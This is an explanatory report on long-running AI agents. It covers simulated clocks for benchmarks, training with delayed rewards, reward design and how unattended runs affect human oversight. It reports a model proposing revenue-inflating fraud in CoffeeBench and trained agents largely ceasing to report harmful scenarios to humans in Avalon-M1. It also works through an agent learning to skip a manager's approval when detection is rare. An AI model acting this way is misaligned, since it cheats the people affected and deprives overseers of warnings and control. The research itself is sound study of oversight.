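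The programs also have to use the simulated date. If the developer's answer gives the day as Tuesday but the computer's clock shows Monday 16:20, the agent may reason from the wrong date, and its files will have the wrong timestamps. SCLATE uses libfaketime, a small library that loads with each program, intercepts its requests to the operating system for the time, and returns the simulated time instead. The harness, its timers, the shell and the memory system then all use the same time, without changes to their source code. This works only for programs that load shared libraries in the usual way, as all the harnesses and memory systems in the study did.

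The future events are on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that found the schedule on Monday could read Tuesday's answer. To prevent this, SCLATE runs the agent under a separate user account that can't open the schedule or the grading files.

Because the clock runs in real time while the agent works, events can interrupt it. An environment that stops the clock during work could not test this. In one Gaia2 scenario, four events happened within 1.2 seconds. The first started a turn, and the other three waited in Claude Code's input queue until the agent's first tool call returned about seven seconds later. The agent then took all three into account in its next step. Across Jung and colleagues' Gaia2 runs with Claude Code, 36% of notifications arrived while the agent was mid-turn.

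### Does the faster clock change the results?

Jung and colleagues checked this by running the same agent, Hermes with Claude Haiku 4.5, in three set-ups: the original Gaia2, SCLATE with a clock that only followed real time, and SCLATE with time jumps. They used 25 timing scenarios and 25 "adaptability" scenarios, in which the agent has to change its plan after an event. They ran each scenario seven times in each set-up, for a total of 1,050 runs.

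Every scheduled event arrived in all three set-ups, in the same order, typically within 0.9 seconds of its planned time and always within 2 seconds. Pass rates overlapped. Moving a scenario from Gaia2 to SCLATE changed the verdict about as often as rerunning it in the same set-up did.

To make the comparison fair, Jung and colleagues had to change how Gaia2 grades agents. The original version grades an agent at its first message to the user and stops the run if the agent fails. An agent that reported "I've sent the emails and am waiting for replies" would therefore be stopped before the replies came. Every timing run with Hermes failed this way, even when the agent would have finished the task on time. For the comparison, Jung and colleagues let the runs in all three set-ups continue to the end, then graded each run as a whole.

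The test is good evidence that SCLATE's scheduler reproduces Gaia2's events correctly, but it covers only one harness and one fairly weak model, and its scenarios last minutes. An error that builds up over many jumps or restarts might not show up in a five-minute scenario. Jung and colleagues understandably did not compare a fast-forwarded month with a month in real time.

### How much time a jump saves

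The saving depends on how much of the task is idle:

speed-up = simulated span / (active time + overhead)

Overhead is the time the environment needs, for example, to start machines, restore saved state and grade the work. The invoice task spans 72 hours but has only 40 minutes of active time, so its speed-up can be at most 108. Ten minutes of overhead would lower that limit to 86.

Jung and colleagues measured the speed-up on MetaClaw, the benchmark they also used to compare memory systems, which has 30 workdays spread over 40 calendar days. Across 100 runs, the median run took 5.9 real hours, a speed-up of about 162 times. The speed-up for all the runs combined was 142 times, which is lower because slow runs make up more of the total time.

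In one slower run, which took 11 hours, the clock jumped 70 times and skipped 39.5 simulated days in 22 real seconds, so nearly all of the 11 hours went on work. On one simulated day, the agent finished its tasks by about 10:30. The clock then jumped 15.6 hours to a memory clean-up at 02:00, ran in real time for the one second the clean-up took, and jumped another eight hours to the next morning.

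The film-night scenario in Gaia2 has far less idle time. It spans 334 simulated seconds and took 201 real ones, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. The clock jumped 102 seconds to the first reply and later jumped 15 and 18 seconds, but the agent was working for the rest of the time. In about half of the timing runs that Jung and colleagues measured, the clock never jumped, and the largest speed-up was 4.3 times. The developer's overnight agent would gain nothing from fast-forwarding because it never pauses.

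A speed-up of 162 therefore comes more from MetaClaw's long nights than from SCLATE's engineering. It also depends on the model's speed, since a model twice as fast would nearly double it. Simulating a colleague can lower the speed-up, because the environment has to wait while a model writes the colleague's reply. In *AutoForge* (2025), a system that builds training environments automatically, the agent's tool calls took almost no time to run, and the bottleneck was waiting for the model that played the user.

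### Current scores and the speed of the model

GPT-5 leads Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* with 42.1%, but the leaderboard has no entries later than September 2025. More recently, Jung and colleagues ran five models in three harnesses on all 800 original scenarios. The table shows the share of timing scenarios passed, followed by the average over all five categories.

| Model | Claude Code | Hermes | Codex |
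|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.4%, 29.6% | 13.8%, 30.6% | 10.0%, 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.1%, 62.8% | 29.4%, 56.2% | 13.8%, 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3F | 27.5%, 44.4% | 28.8%, 51.6% | 23.8%, 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-Flash-Vision | 22.5%, 52.0% | 27.5%, 53.1% | 34.4%, 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.0%, 48.2% | 28.1%, 58.5% | 25.6%, 55.2% |

Timing and adaptability remain hard. No combination passed more than 34.4% of the timing scenarios or 37.5% of the adaptability ones, while most passed over 75% of the search scenarios, where nothing changes during the run. The five models don't include the strongest of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The scores also can't be compared with Meta's leaderboard to measure a year's progress, because the grading and harnesses differ and Meta's total includes two more categories.

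These scores partly measure speed. The simulated clock keeps running while a model generates text, so a slow server or a harness that makes many model calls can cause a missed deadline. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 28.1% of the timing scenarios in Claude Code and 13.8% in Codex. That gap may partly reflect how well the model works with each harness and partly how long each harness takes. The table doesn't separate these effects, and the same model might score higher on faster hardware.

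Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tried to separate them by running the same tasks under different clocks. The 50 tasks are games and imitation websites where the agent must, for instance, win an auction before it closes. One clock followed real time and one paused while the model was thinking. The third advanced according to the amount of text the model produced. If the model generates n tokens before it acts, the action takes effect after

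Δt = n/κ

simulated seconds, with κ set to 64 tokens per second. A model that thinks at length still acts late, but a slow server makes no difference.

| Success at high reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Real-time clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

The ranking of models can also depend on the clock. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI built for quick responses, came third of six models in real time but fifth on the token clock, so fast servers probably helped its real-time ranking. More reasoning helped all six models when the clock paused. On the token clock, it raised Kimi-K3 from 24% to 36% but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 44% to 30%.

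A benchmark with short deadlines should therefore report which clock it used, and preferably give results under more than one. The choice matters much less for the invoice task, because a model that thinks for an extra minute on Monday afternoon still gets its answer on Tuesday morning.

### What a jump takes for granted

A jump is safe only if the queue contains everything that would have happened in the skipped time. A live outside service breaks this condition because it runs in real time. Suppose the invoice agent starts a two-hour build on another company's server and ends its turn. If the build's completion isn't in the queue, the scheduler treats the agent as idle and jumps to Tuesday morning. The build should have finished by then on the simulated clock, but only a few seconds have passed in real time, so the server reports that it is still running.

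Simulated dates can also conflict with real ones. After the first jump, the agent's programs will treat a one-hour login token from a live server as expired, even though the server would still accept it. ARE can connect agents to real apps, which is useful for testing them on the tools they will use later, but moving the simulated clock forward by a night won't deliver a night's email to a real mailbox.

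The environment's designer therefore has to put a copy of each service inside the simulation, or make the scheduler pause the simulated clock until the real service has finished. A copy is practical for an issue tracker or a calendar, but much harder to build for a website that changes for reasons nobody has modelled. *FutureSim* and ReLiveGym avoid some of this work by replaying recorded events, but the agent's actions can't change those events. That is acceptable if the agent only makes forecasts, but not if it needs to ask a developer a question that isn't in the recording.

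### When a script plays the developer

The simulation also has to include people, and more is lost in simulating them. A script contains replies only to the questions its writer expected. It has a reply if the invoice agent asks about the time zone, but not if the agent asks a better question, such as whether customers have already complained. If the agent guesses instead of asking, the event that depends on its question never happens.

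In scenarios with several turns, Gaia2 limits this problem by starting the next turn only if the verifier has accepted the last one. An agent that departs from the expected path therefore doesn't encounter events that no longer make sense. But it also can't notice its mistake the next day and recover, as long real-world tasks often allow.

Scripts also set how long simulated people take to respond. In WaitBench, a benchmark that Hunt and colleagues designed for systems that make agents wait, a simulated person answers approval requests after a random delay and accepts or rejects them by a fixed policy. This is enough for the benchmark's purposes, such as checking that the system delivers each wake-up exactly once and that a task survives when the agent working on it fails. It wouldn't show whether the agent had written a good request, because the delay doesn't depend on how clear the request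 is. A real manager may approve a clear request in five minutes and put off a confusing one until Thursday.

A second model can play the person instead. It can respond to unexpected questions and ask for clarification, but the results then depend on which model plays the part. In CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues gave two competing coffee roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed that the firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report higher revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal when it ran the other firm, while other models often accepted. An evaluator who had tried only Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the rival would have seen the proposals but no fraudulent trades.

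Colleagues played by a model may also be easier to work with than real ones, because they read the whole message and are never away unless the simulation includes an absence. SCLATE's parity test compares one simulation with another, so it can't detect these differences.

An environment could combine the approaches by having a model write each reply and taking the delay from records of how long people at a company took to answer. For example, the model would write the developer's reply on Monday evening, and the scheduler would queue it for Tuesday at 10:00 and move the simulated clock forward to that time. The delays would be realistic on average, but they still wouldn't depend on how clearly the agent had asked.

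## Training models on behaviour that spans days

A simulated clock lets a researcher run the 72-hour invoice task in just over 40 minutes, which is fast enough for testing. Training takes many more attempts, and the training method also has to identify which of the agent's actions led to Thursday's result.

### What a faster clock leaves unsolved

The simulated clock skips idle time but not work, so the median MetaClaw run in SCLATE still took 5.9 hours. Reinforcement learning alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the model. If each update had to wait for runs of that length, 100 updates would take almost 25 days, however many runs happened in parallel. Collecting rollouts is already the slow part for much shorter tasks. In an experiment on software tasks in *PEARL* (2026), it took 81.8% of the total time, even though it used four times as many graphics processors as the updates.

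*DORA* (2026) explains that in synchronous training, a new step can't begin until every rollout of the previous one is complete. One MetaClaw run took 11 hours, so runs that finished in six would have waited another five for it. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to make the training asynchronous. Finished episodes go into a queue, and the learner takes 64 of them for each update without waiting for the others.

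The drawback is that long rollouts are out of date by the time they finish. If the learner updates the model every half hour, a 5.9-hour rollout comes from a version about 12 updates old, and the current model might act differently. *DORA* gives the usual limit on this lag as

v(θ) − v(w) ≤ K

where v(θ) is the number of the current version, v(w) the number of the version that produced the rollout, and K the largest gap allowed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, kept training stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight with a 30-billion-parameter model. They also removed another source of delay. Many methods judge an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task, so the learner has to wait for the whole group. Hu and colleagues run each task once and compare its score with the average of the batch.

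Parallel attempts also need separate files and memory. If two attempts at the invoice task shared a notes file, one agent could read what the other had found. SCLATE saves the agent's files and the memory system's data separately, so it can restore either or both on a new machine. It does not load an incomplete copy, which might pair Tuesday's notes with Monday's code.

### Crediting Tuesday's note for Thursday's result

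Suppose the agent writes "don't touch the shared date function" in its notes on Tuesday, and this warning prevents a failed release on Thursday, when the environment first scores the result. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to that score. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls it the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and argues that it gets harder as the model's interactions become more complex.

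The simplest solution gives every action in an attempt the same credit. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at one task. If attempt i scores R<sub>i</sub>, everything the model wrote in that attempt receives

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive value makes that behaviour more likely. Tuesday's warning gets the same credit as a pointless search on Monday. Over many attempts, the credit for pointless searches should average out because they occur in both good and bad attempts, but each attempt is long and expensive.

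Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-R2* that memory also makes it unfair to compare whole attempts. An agent that wrote no warning in its notes on Tuesday may work well on Thursday and still score below an agent that worked badly from better notes. Yan and colleagues keep this comparison but also compare reruns of individual sessions. They pick some sessions at random, restore the memory saved just before each one, and run the session several times. Because these reruns start from the same memory, differences between them come from the session itself.

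On questions about long conversations, the added comparison raised the model's score for matching the correct answers from 46.6 to 49.7 out of 100. Gradually lengthening the training episodes mattered much more. When training started at 32 sessions per episode, the validation score peaked at 47 and then fell to 27, while the share of needed facts missing from memory rose from under 10% to over 70%. When training started at 8 sessions and moved to 16 and then 32, the score settled at about 50, with under 7% of the facts missing. An agent that has not yet learned to keep good notes damages all its later sessions, so long episodes at the start of training mostly show it the consequences of its own early mistakes.

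Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, measure the value of a note directly. Each time the model rewrites its memory, they test the old and new versions on the current task and all later ones. If F<sub>t,j</sub> is the score on task j using the memory after rewrite t, the rewrite's gain is

MG<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>j=t</sub><sup>N</sup> (F<sub>t,j</sub> − F<sub>t−1,j</sub>)

Suppose that Tuesday's warning leaves the chance of success on Tuesday at 80% but raises it on Thursday from 50% to 90%. The gain is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Scoring only Tuesday's work would give the warning no credit. Adding up both days' scores with the new notes would give it 1.7, even though the total would have been 1.3 with the old notes.

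Tang and colleagues trained a model in this way to keep notes while reading scientific papers in pieces. Its notes shrank from an average of 202 tokens to 43, and its main extraction score rose from 37.8 to 51.3. The comparison is practical there because a second model can quickly answer the same question from both sets of notes, and the correct answers are known. For the invoice agent, it would mean running Thursday's work twice for every note. *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses a rule that needs less computation, giving every note-writing session the average score of the question sessions in the same attempt. That rule rewards early notes for later results, but it gives useful and useless notes from the same attempt the same score.

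### Twenty simulated days with a teacher

Jung and colleagues used SCLATE to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by on-policy distillation, which doesn't need a final score. The small model, called the student, does the work, and a larger one, the teacher, judges each token the student writes. For a token y, the credit is

A(y) = −[log π<sub>student</sub>(y) − log π<sub>teacher</sub>(y)]

where π is the probability each model gives to that token. The credit is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did. The teacher was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It also saw the benchmark's corrective feedback for the current round of work, which the student never saw.

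Jung and colleagues trained the student on the 227 rounds of MetaClaw's simulated days 1 to 20 and tested it on the 119 rounds of days 21 to 30, which are harder. They repeated this for six combinations of harness and memory:

| Configuration | Before | After | Gain in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no memory | 9.2% | 16.8% | 7.6 | 0.039 |
| Claude Code, Mem0 | 10.1% | 21.8% | 11.8 | 0.023 |
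| Claude Code, Hindsight | 16.0% | 16.8% | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Hermes, no memory | 8.4% | 18.5% | 10.1 | 0.047 |
| Hermes, Mem0 | 8.4% | 16.0% | 7.6 | 0.17 |
| Hermes, Hindsight | 10.1% | 20.2% | 10.1 | 0.051 |

Accuracy on the unseen days rose in all six configurations, by 7.6 to 11.8 points in five of them. The gain was statistically significant in three of the six. Even the best configuration, which went from 12 correct rounds to 26, still failed almost four rounds in five.

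Configurations without memory gained 8.9 points on average and those with memory gained 7.6, so much of the improvement probably came from something other than better use of memory, such as learning the five procedural rules that recur throughout the benchmark. Jung and colleagues separately tested Hermes and Mem0 by training on the first two thirds of each day's rounds and testing on the rest. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.1%, so the model did much better on new rounds from days it had partly seen than on entirely new days.

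Training changed what the model wrote to memory. In the Hindsight configurations, the student model also extracts the facts that the memory system stores. With Hermes, the share of facts that included a reason for recording them rose from 1.1% to 19.6%, and the share that mentioned one of the procedural rules rose from 23.6% to 40.6%. Before training, most facts were about the user, for instance that the user was checking whether files followed certain conventions. Afterwards, more of them recorded what the agent had made and why. The trained model's facts were longer, but they still mentioned rules more often than the untrained model's facts of similar length.

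These notes look better, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused the higher scores. Jung and colleagues could have tested this by giving the trained model's notes to the untrained one. In Claude Code, training with Hindsight produced only one more correct round on the unseen days.

The teacher also gave its signal one round at a time. A note from day 3 got the same credit whether or not it helped on day 9, so this training covered many days but did not solve delayed credit. Jung and colleagues did use real task scores for reinforcement learning, but only on programming tasks that fit in a single session. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 9.8% to 26.5% in Claude Code and from 28.8% to 33.6% in Codex. Neither experiment rewarded the model for a result that depended on its own notes from an earlier day.

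### Human guidance during 30-hour runs

People can also correct an agent while it works, hours before any final score. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had annotators supervise Claude Sonnet 4 on 18 AI research tasks, in some cases for over 30 hours. The annotators checked in from time to time and typed advice when the agent was going wrong. The system delivered the advice with the agent's next tool result, so the agent never had to stop and wait.

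Fu and colleagues then filtered the recordings. A simple rule excluded actions that had caused an error, and a language model excluded those that contradicted the advice. Finally, they trained the open model GLM-4.5 to imitate the remaining actions. This is supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples instead of a reward. They tested the results on 20 other research tasks:

| Version of GLM-4.5 | Average final score |
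|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.85 |
| Trained without human advice | 12.66 |
| Trained with advice, bad actions included | 18.46 |
| Trained with advice, bad actions excluded | 21.86 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared when the recordings contained no human advice. This strongly supports the method, though there were only 20 tasks, and one of them accounts for about a quarter of the improvement in average best scores. The trained model also made better use of long runs. Its scores kept rising for 16 hours, while the untrained model's levelled off after four.

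The method needs skilled people who are available for days. It also doesn't teach an agent when to ask for help, because the advice in the recordings arrives without a request.

### Learning to wait

In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a job takes more than an hour. The untrained GLM-4.5 waited 30 or 60 seconds at a time, then stopped the job while it was still loading its software. The trained model chose long sleeps and let the job finish. It learned to do this from training examples, but a reward can also teach an agent to wait.

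In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) train agents to observe and decide as rarely as possible without doing the task any worse. An agent can commit to waiting for a fixed number of steps, during which it does neither. Each attempt gets two scores. J<sup>0</sup> is the task reward, and J<sup>1</sup> = −D, where D is the number of times the agent observed and made a decision. They rank policies by J<sup>0</sup> and use J<sup>1</sup> only to break ties.

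Watson and colleagues trained an agent to play a cooking game in which soup takes 18 steps to cook and the agent can wait for 5 or 15 steps at a time. The agent fetched a dish while the soup cooked and took two 5-step waits, finishing in 33 steps. Any policy that included a 15-step wait would have needed at least 37. They also gave the option to wait to agents that already played Pong or balanced a pole perfectly. Those agents then spent well over half their time waiting and performed just as well.

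The more common approach combines the two scores into one reward, r<sup>0</sup> + λr<sup>1</sup>, where λ sets the penalty for each look. If λ is zero, the agent has no reason to wait, and if it is very large, the agent waits as much as it can, regardless of how the task goes. λ therefore has to be tuned separately for each task. Watson and colleagues' strict ordering performed about as well as the best of eight values of λ, without this tuning.

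These are small games and control problems, and the agents saw everything relevant, including a countdown for the soup. Watson and colleagues expect their method to work well only under such conditions. The invoice agent has no countdown to the developer's reply, so it would have to learn from experience how long people usually take.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) makes a similar choice for language models. Its training system advances the clock according to the number of tokens the model writes, and jumps to the next event if the model waits. The system produces examples for the model to imitate, so it doesn't test a reward for waiting either.

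### Agents that wait for each other

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) come closer to that by training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and an agent that needs another's work can call a tool that pauses it until a message arrives. The time limit for an episode rose during training from two hours to just over five.

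Zarov and colleagues gave all the agents in an organisation one shared reward and credited everything they wrote equally, without trying to estimate what each agent contributed. The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set still rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 updates, so reinforcement learning on episodes of several hours can work without precise credit assignment. Training did need a lot of data, as each update used 200 groups of 16 attempts at first and up to 900 groups later. The researchers also favoured tasks that give partial scores along the way, such as the share of tests passed, so that the model could still learn from attempts stopped at the time limit. The invoice task offers little partial credit, because a fix does almost nothing for customers until someone releases it.

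Five hours of teamwork also differs from a task that spans three days but involves 40 minutes of work. The agents waited for other copies of the same model rather than for a manager who might be travelling, and no episode spanned a night.

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents behaved in three invented scenarios at ten points during training, with 30 runs each time:

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reports to humans at update 50 | Reports to humans later |
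|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | No agent did | In every run | In at most 7% of runs from update 100 |
| Other agents press for a cyberattack | No agent joined | In 77% of runs | In 0–3% of runs from update 150 |
| A company wants engineers to sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused | By 68% of engineers | By 36–38% at updates 165–170, and 53% at update 200 |

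The agents kept refusing to cause harm, but in two of the three scenarios they almost stopped reporting the problem to people. In the third, reporting fell and then largely recovered. In most runs the agents still considered alerting someone, so the decline doesn't mean they had stopped noticing the problem.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they stress that their experiments do not isolate the cause. They had no comparable training run with a single agent, so the shared reward, the long episodes or reinforcement learning in general could be responsible. They plan to try rewarding reports.

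### A reward for the invoice task

The reward for the invoice agent should at least count whether customers get a correct fix, how late it is, how many needless questions and wake-ups there were, and whether the agent did anything without approval. A simple version is

R = 100C − H − 2Q − 0.1W − 1000U

C is 1 if a correct fix goes out and 0 otherwise. H is the hours of delay the agent caused, Q the number of needless questions, W the number of times the agent woke up and found nothing new, and U the number of unapproved actions. The weights are illustrative.

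Suppose a careful agent asks its one useful question, checks for replies every three hours and waits for approval. In 5% of attempts its fix is wrong, and in another 5% the manager never approves the release, so the result is worth 90 points on average. Over 72 hours the agent makes 24 checks, two of which find a reply. The other 22 reduce its reward by 2.2 points. It notices each reply an hour and a half late on average, which takes off another 3 points and leaves an average reward of 84.8 points.

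The table compares the careful agent with five others, each of which would outscore it if the designer left out one term.

| Term left out | Behaviour that then wins | Its reward without the term | The careful agent's reward without the term | Its reward with all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Closes the issue immediately | 0 | −5.2 | 0 |
| Lateness | Checks only once a day | 89.9 | 87.8 | 65.9 |
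| Needless questions | Asks nine extra questions, which raises the value of the result to 92 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 68.8 |
| Needless wake-ups | Checks every minute | 90.0 | 87.0 | −341.8 |
| Unapproved actions | Releases the fix on Tuesday without asking the manager | 93.0 | 84.8 | −907.0 |

The careful agent does best with all five terms, but the exact definition of each term also matters. If H counted the whole 72 hours, the agent would lose points for the manager's slowness and might learn to pester the manager or hurry the request. H should count only the time the agent wastes, such as any delay between the approval and the release. Zarov and colleagues' agents had a deadline but no penalty for lateness, so finishing early earned them nothing extra. The developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash say they do subtract a penalty for slowness from a shared reward.

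Q could count the questions that fail the test in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, such as those whose answers the agent could have looked up, but it should exclude requests for approval.

A large penalty for unapproved actions works only if the environment detects them. Skipping the approval gains 8.2 points. If the grader detected only one unapproved release in 200, the penalty of 1,000 would subtract 5 points on average, and the agent would learn to skip the approval. A safer design has the harness block such releases in both training and real use, and penalizes attempts to get around the block.

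Watson and colleagues' strict ordering would avoid some of these weights, since no number of saved wake-ups could make up for a worse result. However, it would balance lateness against wake-ups poorly. If lateness always came first, the agent would make thousands of checks to save a few minutes, so that trade-off needs a weight.

The formula also doesn't reward the agent for reporting problems outside its task. If the agent finds that a colleague's script is about to delete customer records, for example, telling someone earns no points and may delay the fix. If Zarov and colleagues' explanation is right, training with this reward could make such warnings rarer, so the designer should include some episodes where an alarm is warranted and raising it earns points.

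### From simulated days to real ones

None of these studies tests whether training on simulated days makes an agent better at real work that lasts several days. They test other kinds of transfer:

| Study | What the model trained on | What the test used |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 20 simulated workdays | 10 later simulated workdays |
| Jung and colleagues | Single-session programming tasks | Other single-session programming tasks |
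| Yan and colleagues | Recorded conversations | Other recorded conversations |
| Tang and colleagues | Scientific papers | Other papers and website privacy policies |
| Fu and colleagues | Research tasks in real time, with human advice | Other research tasks in real time |
| Zarov and colleagues | Episodes of up to about five hours | Other benchmarks, including tasks of up to 12 hours |

Fu and colleagues come closest to real conditions, because their agents ran real computing jobs for many hours. But they trained the agents in real time, so their results can't show whether what an agent learns on a simulated clock carries over to a real one.

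Behaviour learned in simulation may not work as well in a real workplace. If the simulated developer always answers at 10:00 the next morning, an agent can earn a high reward by sleeping until then, but it would waste hours in a company where people reply in the evening. Varying the delays in training should help. To test this, a company could randomly assign similar tasks to trained and untrained versions of the same model for several weeks, with real colleagues answering, and compare the results, delays, questions and unapproved actions.

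## What long unattended stretches do to human oversight

Real colleagues can answer an agent's questions, and they can also notice when it is making a mistake and stop it. They have fewer chances to do this when the agent works alone for hours, but the length of a task is a poor guide to how many chances remain.

### When someone can still change the outcome

An opportunity for oversight is a moment when a person has the information, time, authority and means to change the outcome. Someone who lacks any of the four can't correct the agent, however closely they watch it. The invoice task could produce all of these moments:

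| Moment | What the person lacks | Opportunity? |
|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday morning the developer reads the agent's question and its work so far | Nothing | Yes |
| On Wednesday the accountant sees that the fix would change old invoices, but has no say in releases | Authority | No |
| On Thursday the manager approves the release on a phone between two meetings | Information and time | No |
| Two minutes later the developer spots an error, but the harness holds all messages until the run ends | Means | No |
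| On Friday a customer complains about a wrong invoice that has already gone out | Time | No |

The accountant could still warn the manager, who would then have a real opportunity on Thursday. But a manager may waste that opportunity by skimming the change, even with a free afternoon.

The long waits in this task are good for oversight. From Tuesday 10:15 to Thursday 15:55 the agent does nothing, so no unseen work builds up, and anyone with access can read the fix on its branch. Waiting also has risks, since approvals can become outdated.

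### Actions between looks

A better measure than the calendar span is the number of actions an agent takes between one look by a person and the next. If the agent takes r actions a minute and nobody looks for u minutes, the number is

N = ru

At an illustrative three actions a minute, the invoice task compares with the developer's overnight run as follows:

| | Invoice task | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|
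| Calendar span | 72 hours | 8 hours |
| Active time | 40 minutes | 8 hours |
| Actions in total | 120 | 1,440 |
| Most actions between looks | 60 | 1,440 |

The invoice task lasts nine times as long as the overnight run, but the overnight run has 24 times as many actions between human checks. The figure of 60 assumes the developer and the manager both read the work before replying. If neither does, all 120 actions go unseen.

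One email to the wrong customer may do more harm than reading a thousand files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls that customers' programs had made through Anthropic's models, and classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, 60 actions would include an irreversible one at most about half the time, and 1,440 would include about 12. These estimates are rough because Claude did the classifying and the average covers very different agents. A coding agent that can only edit its own branch might take no irreversible actions all night, while one that answers customers' emails might take hundreds.

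### How people supervise Claude Code

The same study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user, a period Anthropic calls a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined and people had gone back from holiday projects to ordinary work.

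The rise was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation and that users were also giving the agent more freedom. Its figures on experience fit this:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

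According to Anthropic, experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. A new user who approves each command has little need to interrupt, because refusing the next command has the same effect. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes instead that experienced users don't step in much more often than new users, and leave about 91% of turns alone.

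Experienced users may interrupt more because they are paying closer attention, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who starts, since those who distrust the agent may stop using it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

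People supervised harder work less. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a human in the loop where there was none.

Claude Code also gives users chances to oversee it by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

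When an agent asks a question, the user can learn of a problem without watching the agent work. This helps only with problems the agent detects. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Prompts from users whom Claude rated as experts in their task led to 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. Knowing a subject well apparently lets people give the agent more to do at once, so the people best able to spot its mistakes also leave it alone for more steps.

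Both studies predate August 2026, when automated approval became the default on several Claude Code plans, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably much higher now.

### What interactive sessions can't show

The newer study excludes use without a person at the keyboard, although Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. The earlier study's figures on turns also come only from interactive sessions. Neither study can show how people oversee an agent that starts from an assigned issue or a timer.

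The length of a turn doesn't measure how long an agent goes unattended. A user may watch every step of a 45-minute turn and be able to stop it at any point. A background agent may work for one minute at 02:00 and send an email that nobody reads until 09:00.

Interruption rates are also hard to interpret for background work. If users interrupt 9% of turns while they are at the computer, a lower rate overnight could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that nobody was there to interrupt it. Anthropic's data on customers' programs include background agents, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls into one session or see whether a person reviewed the result later.

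A company could fill this gap from its own logs. For each run, it would need to know how many actions the agent took since a person last looked, how long the result waited before someone opened it, and whether the person who approved the change had opened it. It should also record how often people stopped or reversed the work, because reviews that never lead to changes may be cursory.

### The argument that oversight weakens

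The worry about long unattended stretches can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Oversight works only if someone notices a problem in time to change the outcome.
2. Longer unattended stretches contain more actions that nobody has seen.
3. Reviewing those actions afterwards is too late or too shallow to make up for this.
4. No other safeguard makes up for it either.

If all four claims are true, longer stretches weaken oversight. Few people dispute that overseers have to notice problems, or that an agent does more in eight hours than in 20 minutes. People disagree mostly about how much overseers noticed before the stretches got longer, and what review and other safeguards can achieve.

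### Does frequent approval help people notice?

People who approve every action often do so without thinking. An agent that stops every minute gives its user many chances to notice a problem, but the user may take few of them. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Removing prompts like these may therefore reduce oversight only slightly.

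Even if this objection is right, somebody or something still has to notice the problem. But the alternative to an overnight run is often a tired person pressing "yes", and a single careful review in the morning could easily be better. If that review caught a given fault 50% of the time, it would be more than three times as likely to catch it as the testers were, even though it happens once instead of hundreds of times.

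People also seem to judge more carefully when they have something substantial to review. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. For the overnight run, reviewing the agent's plan for ten minutes at 22:00 would probably be more useful than answering a prompt for each command.

However, besides approving commands, a person at the keyboard can see when an agent is stuck or has misunderstood the task. If an agent starts on the wrong approach at 22:05, a user who is watching might stop it within five minutes, but overnight it might continue for eight hours. Even if nothing dangerous happens, the developer then has a night's worth of wrong work to sort out.

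### Work that waits on a branch

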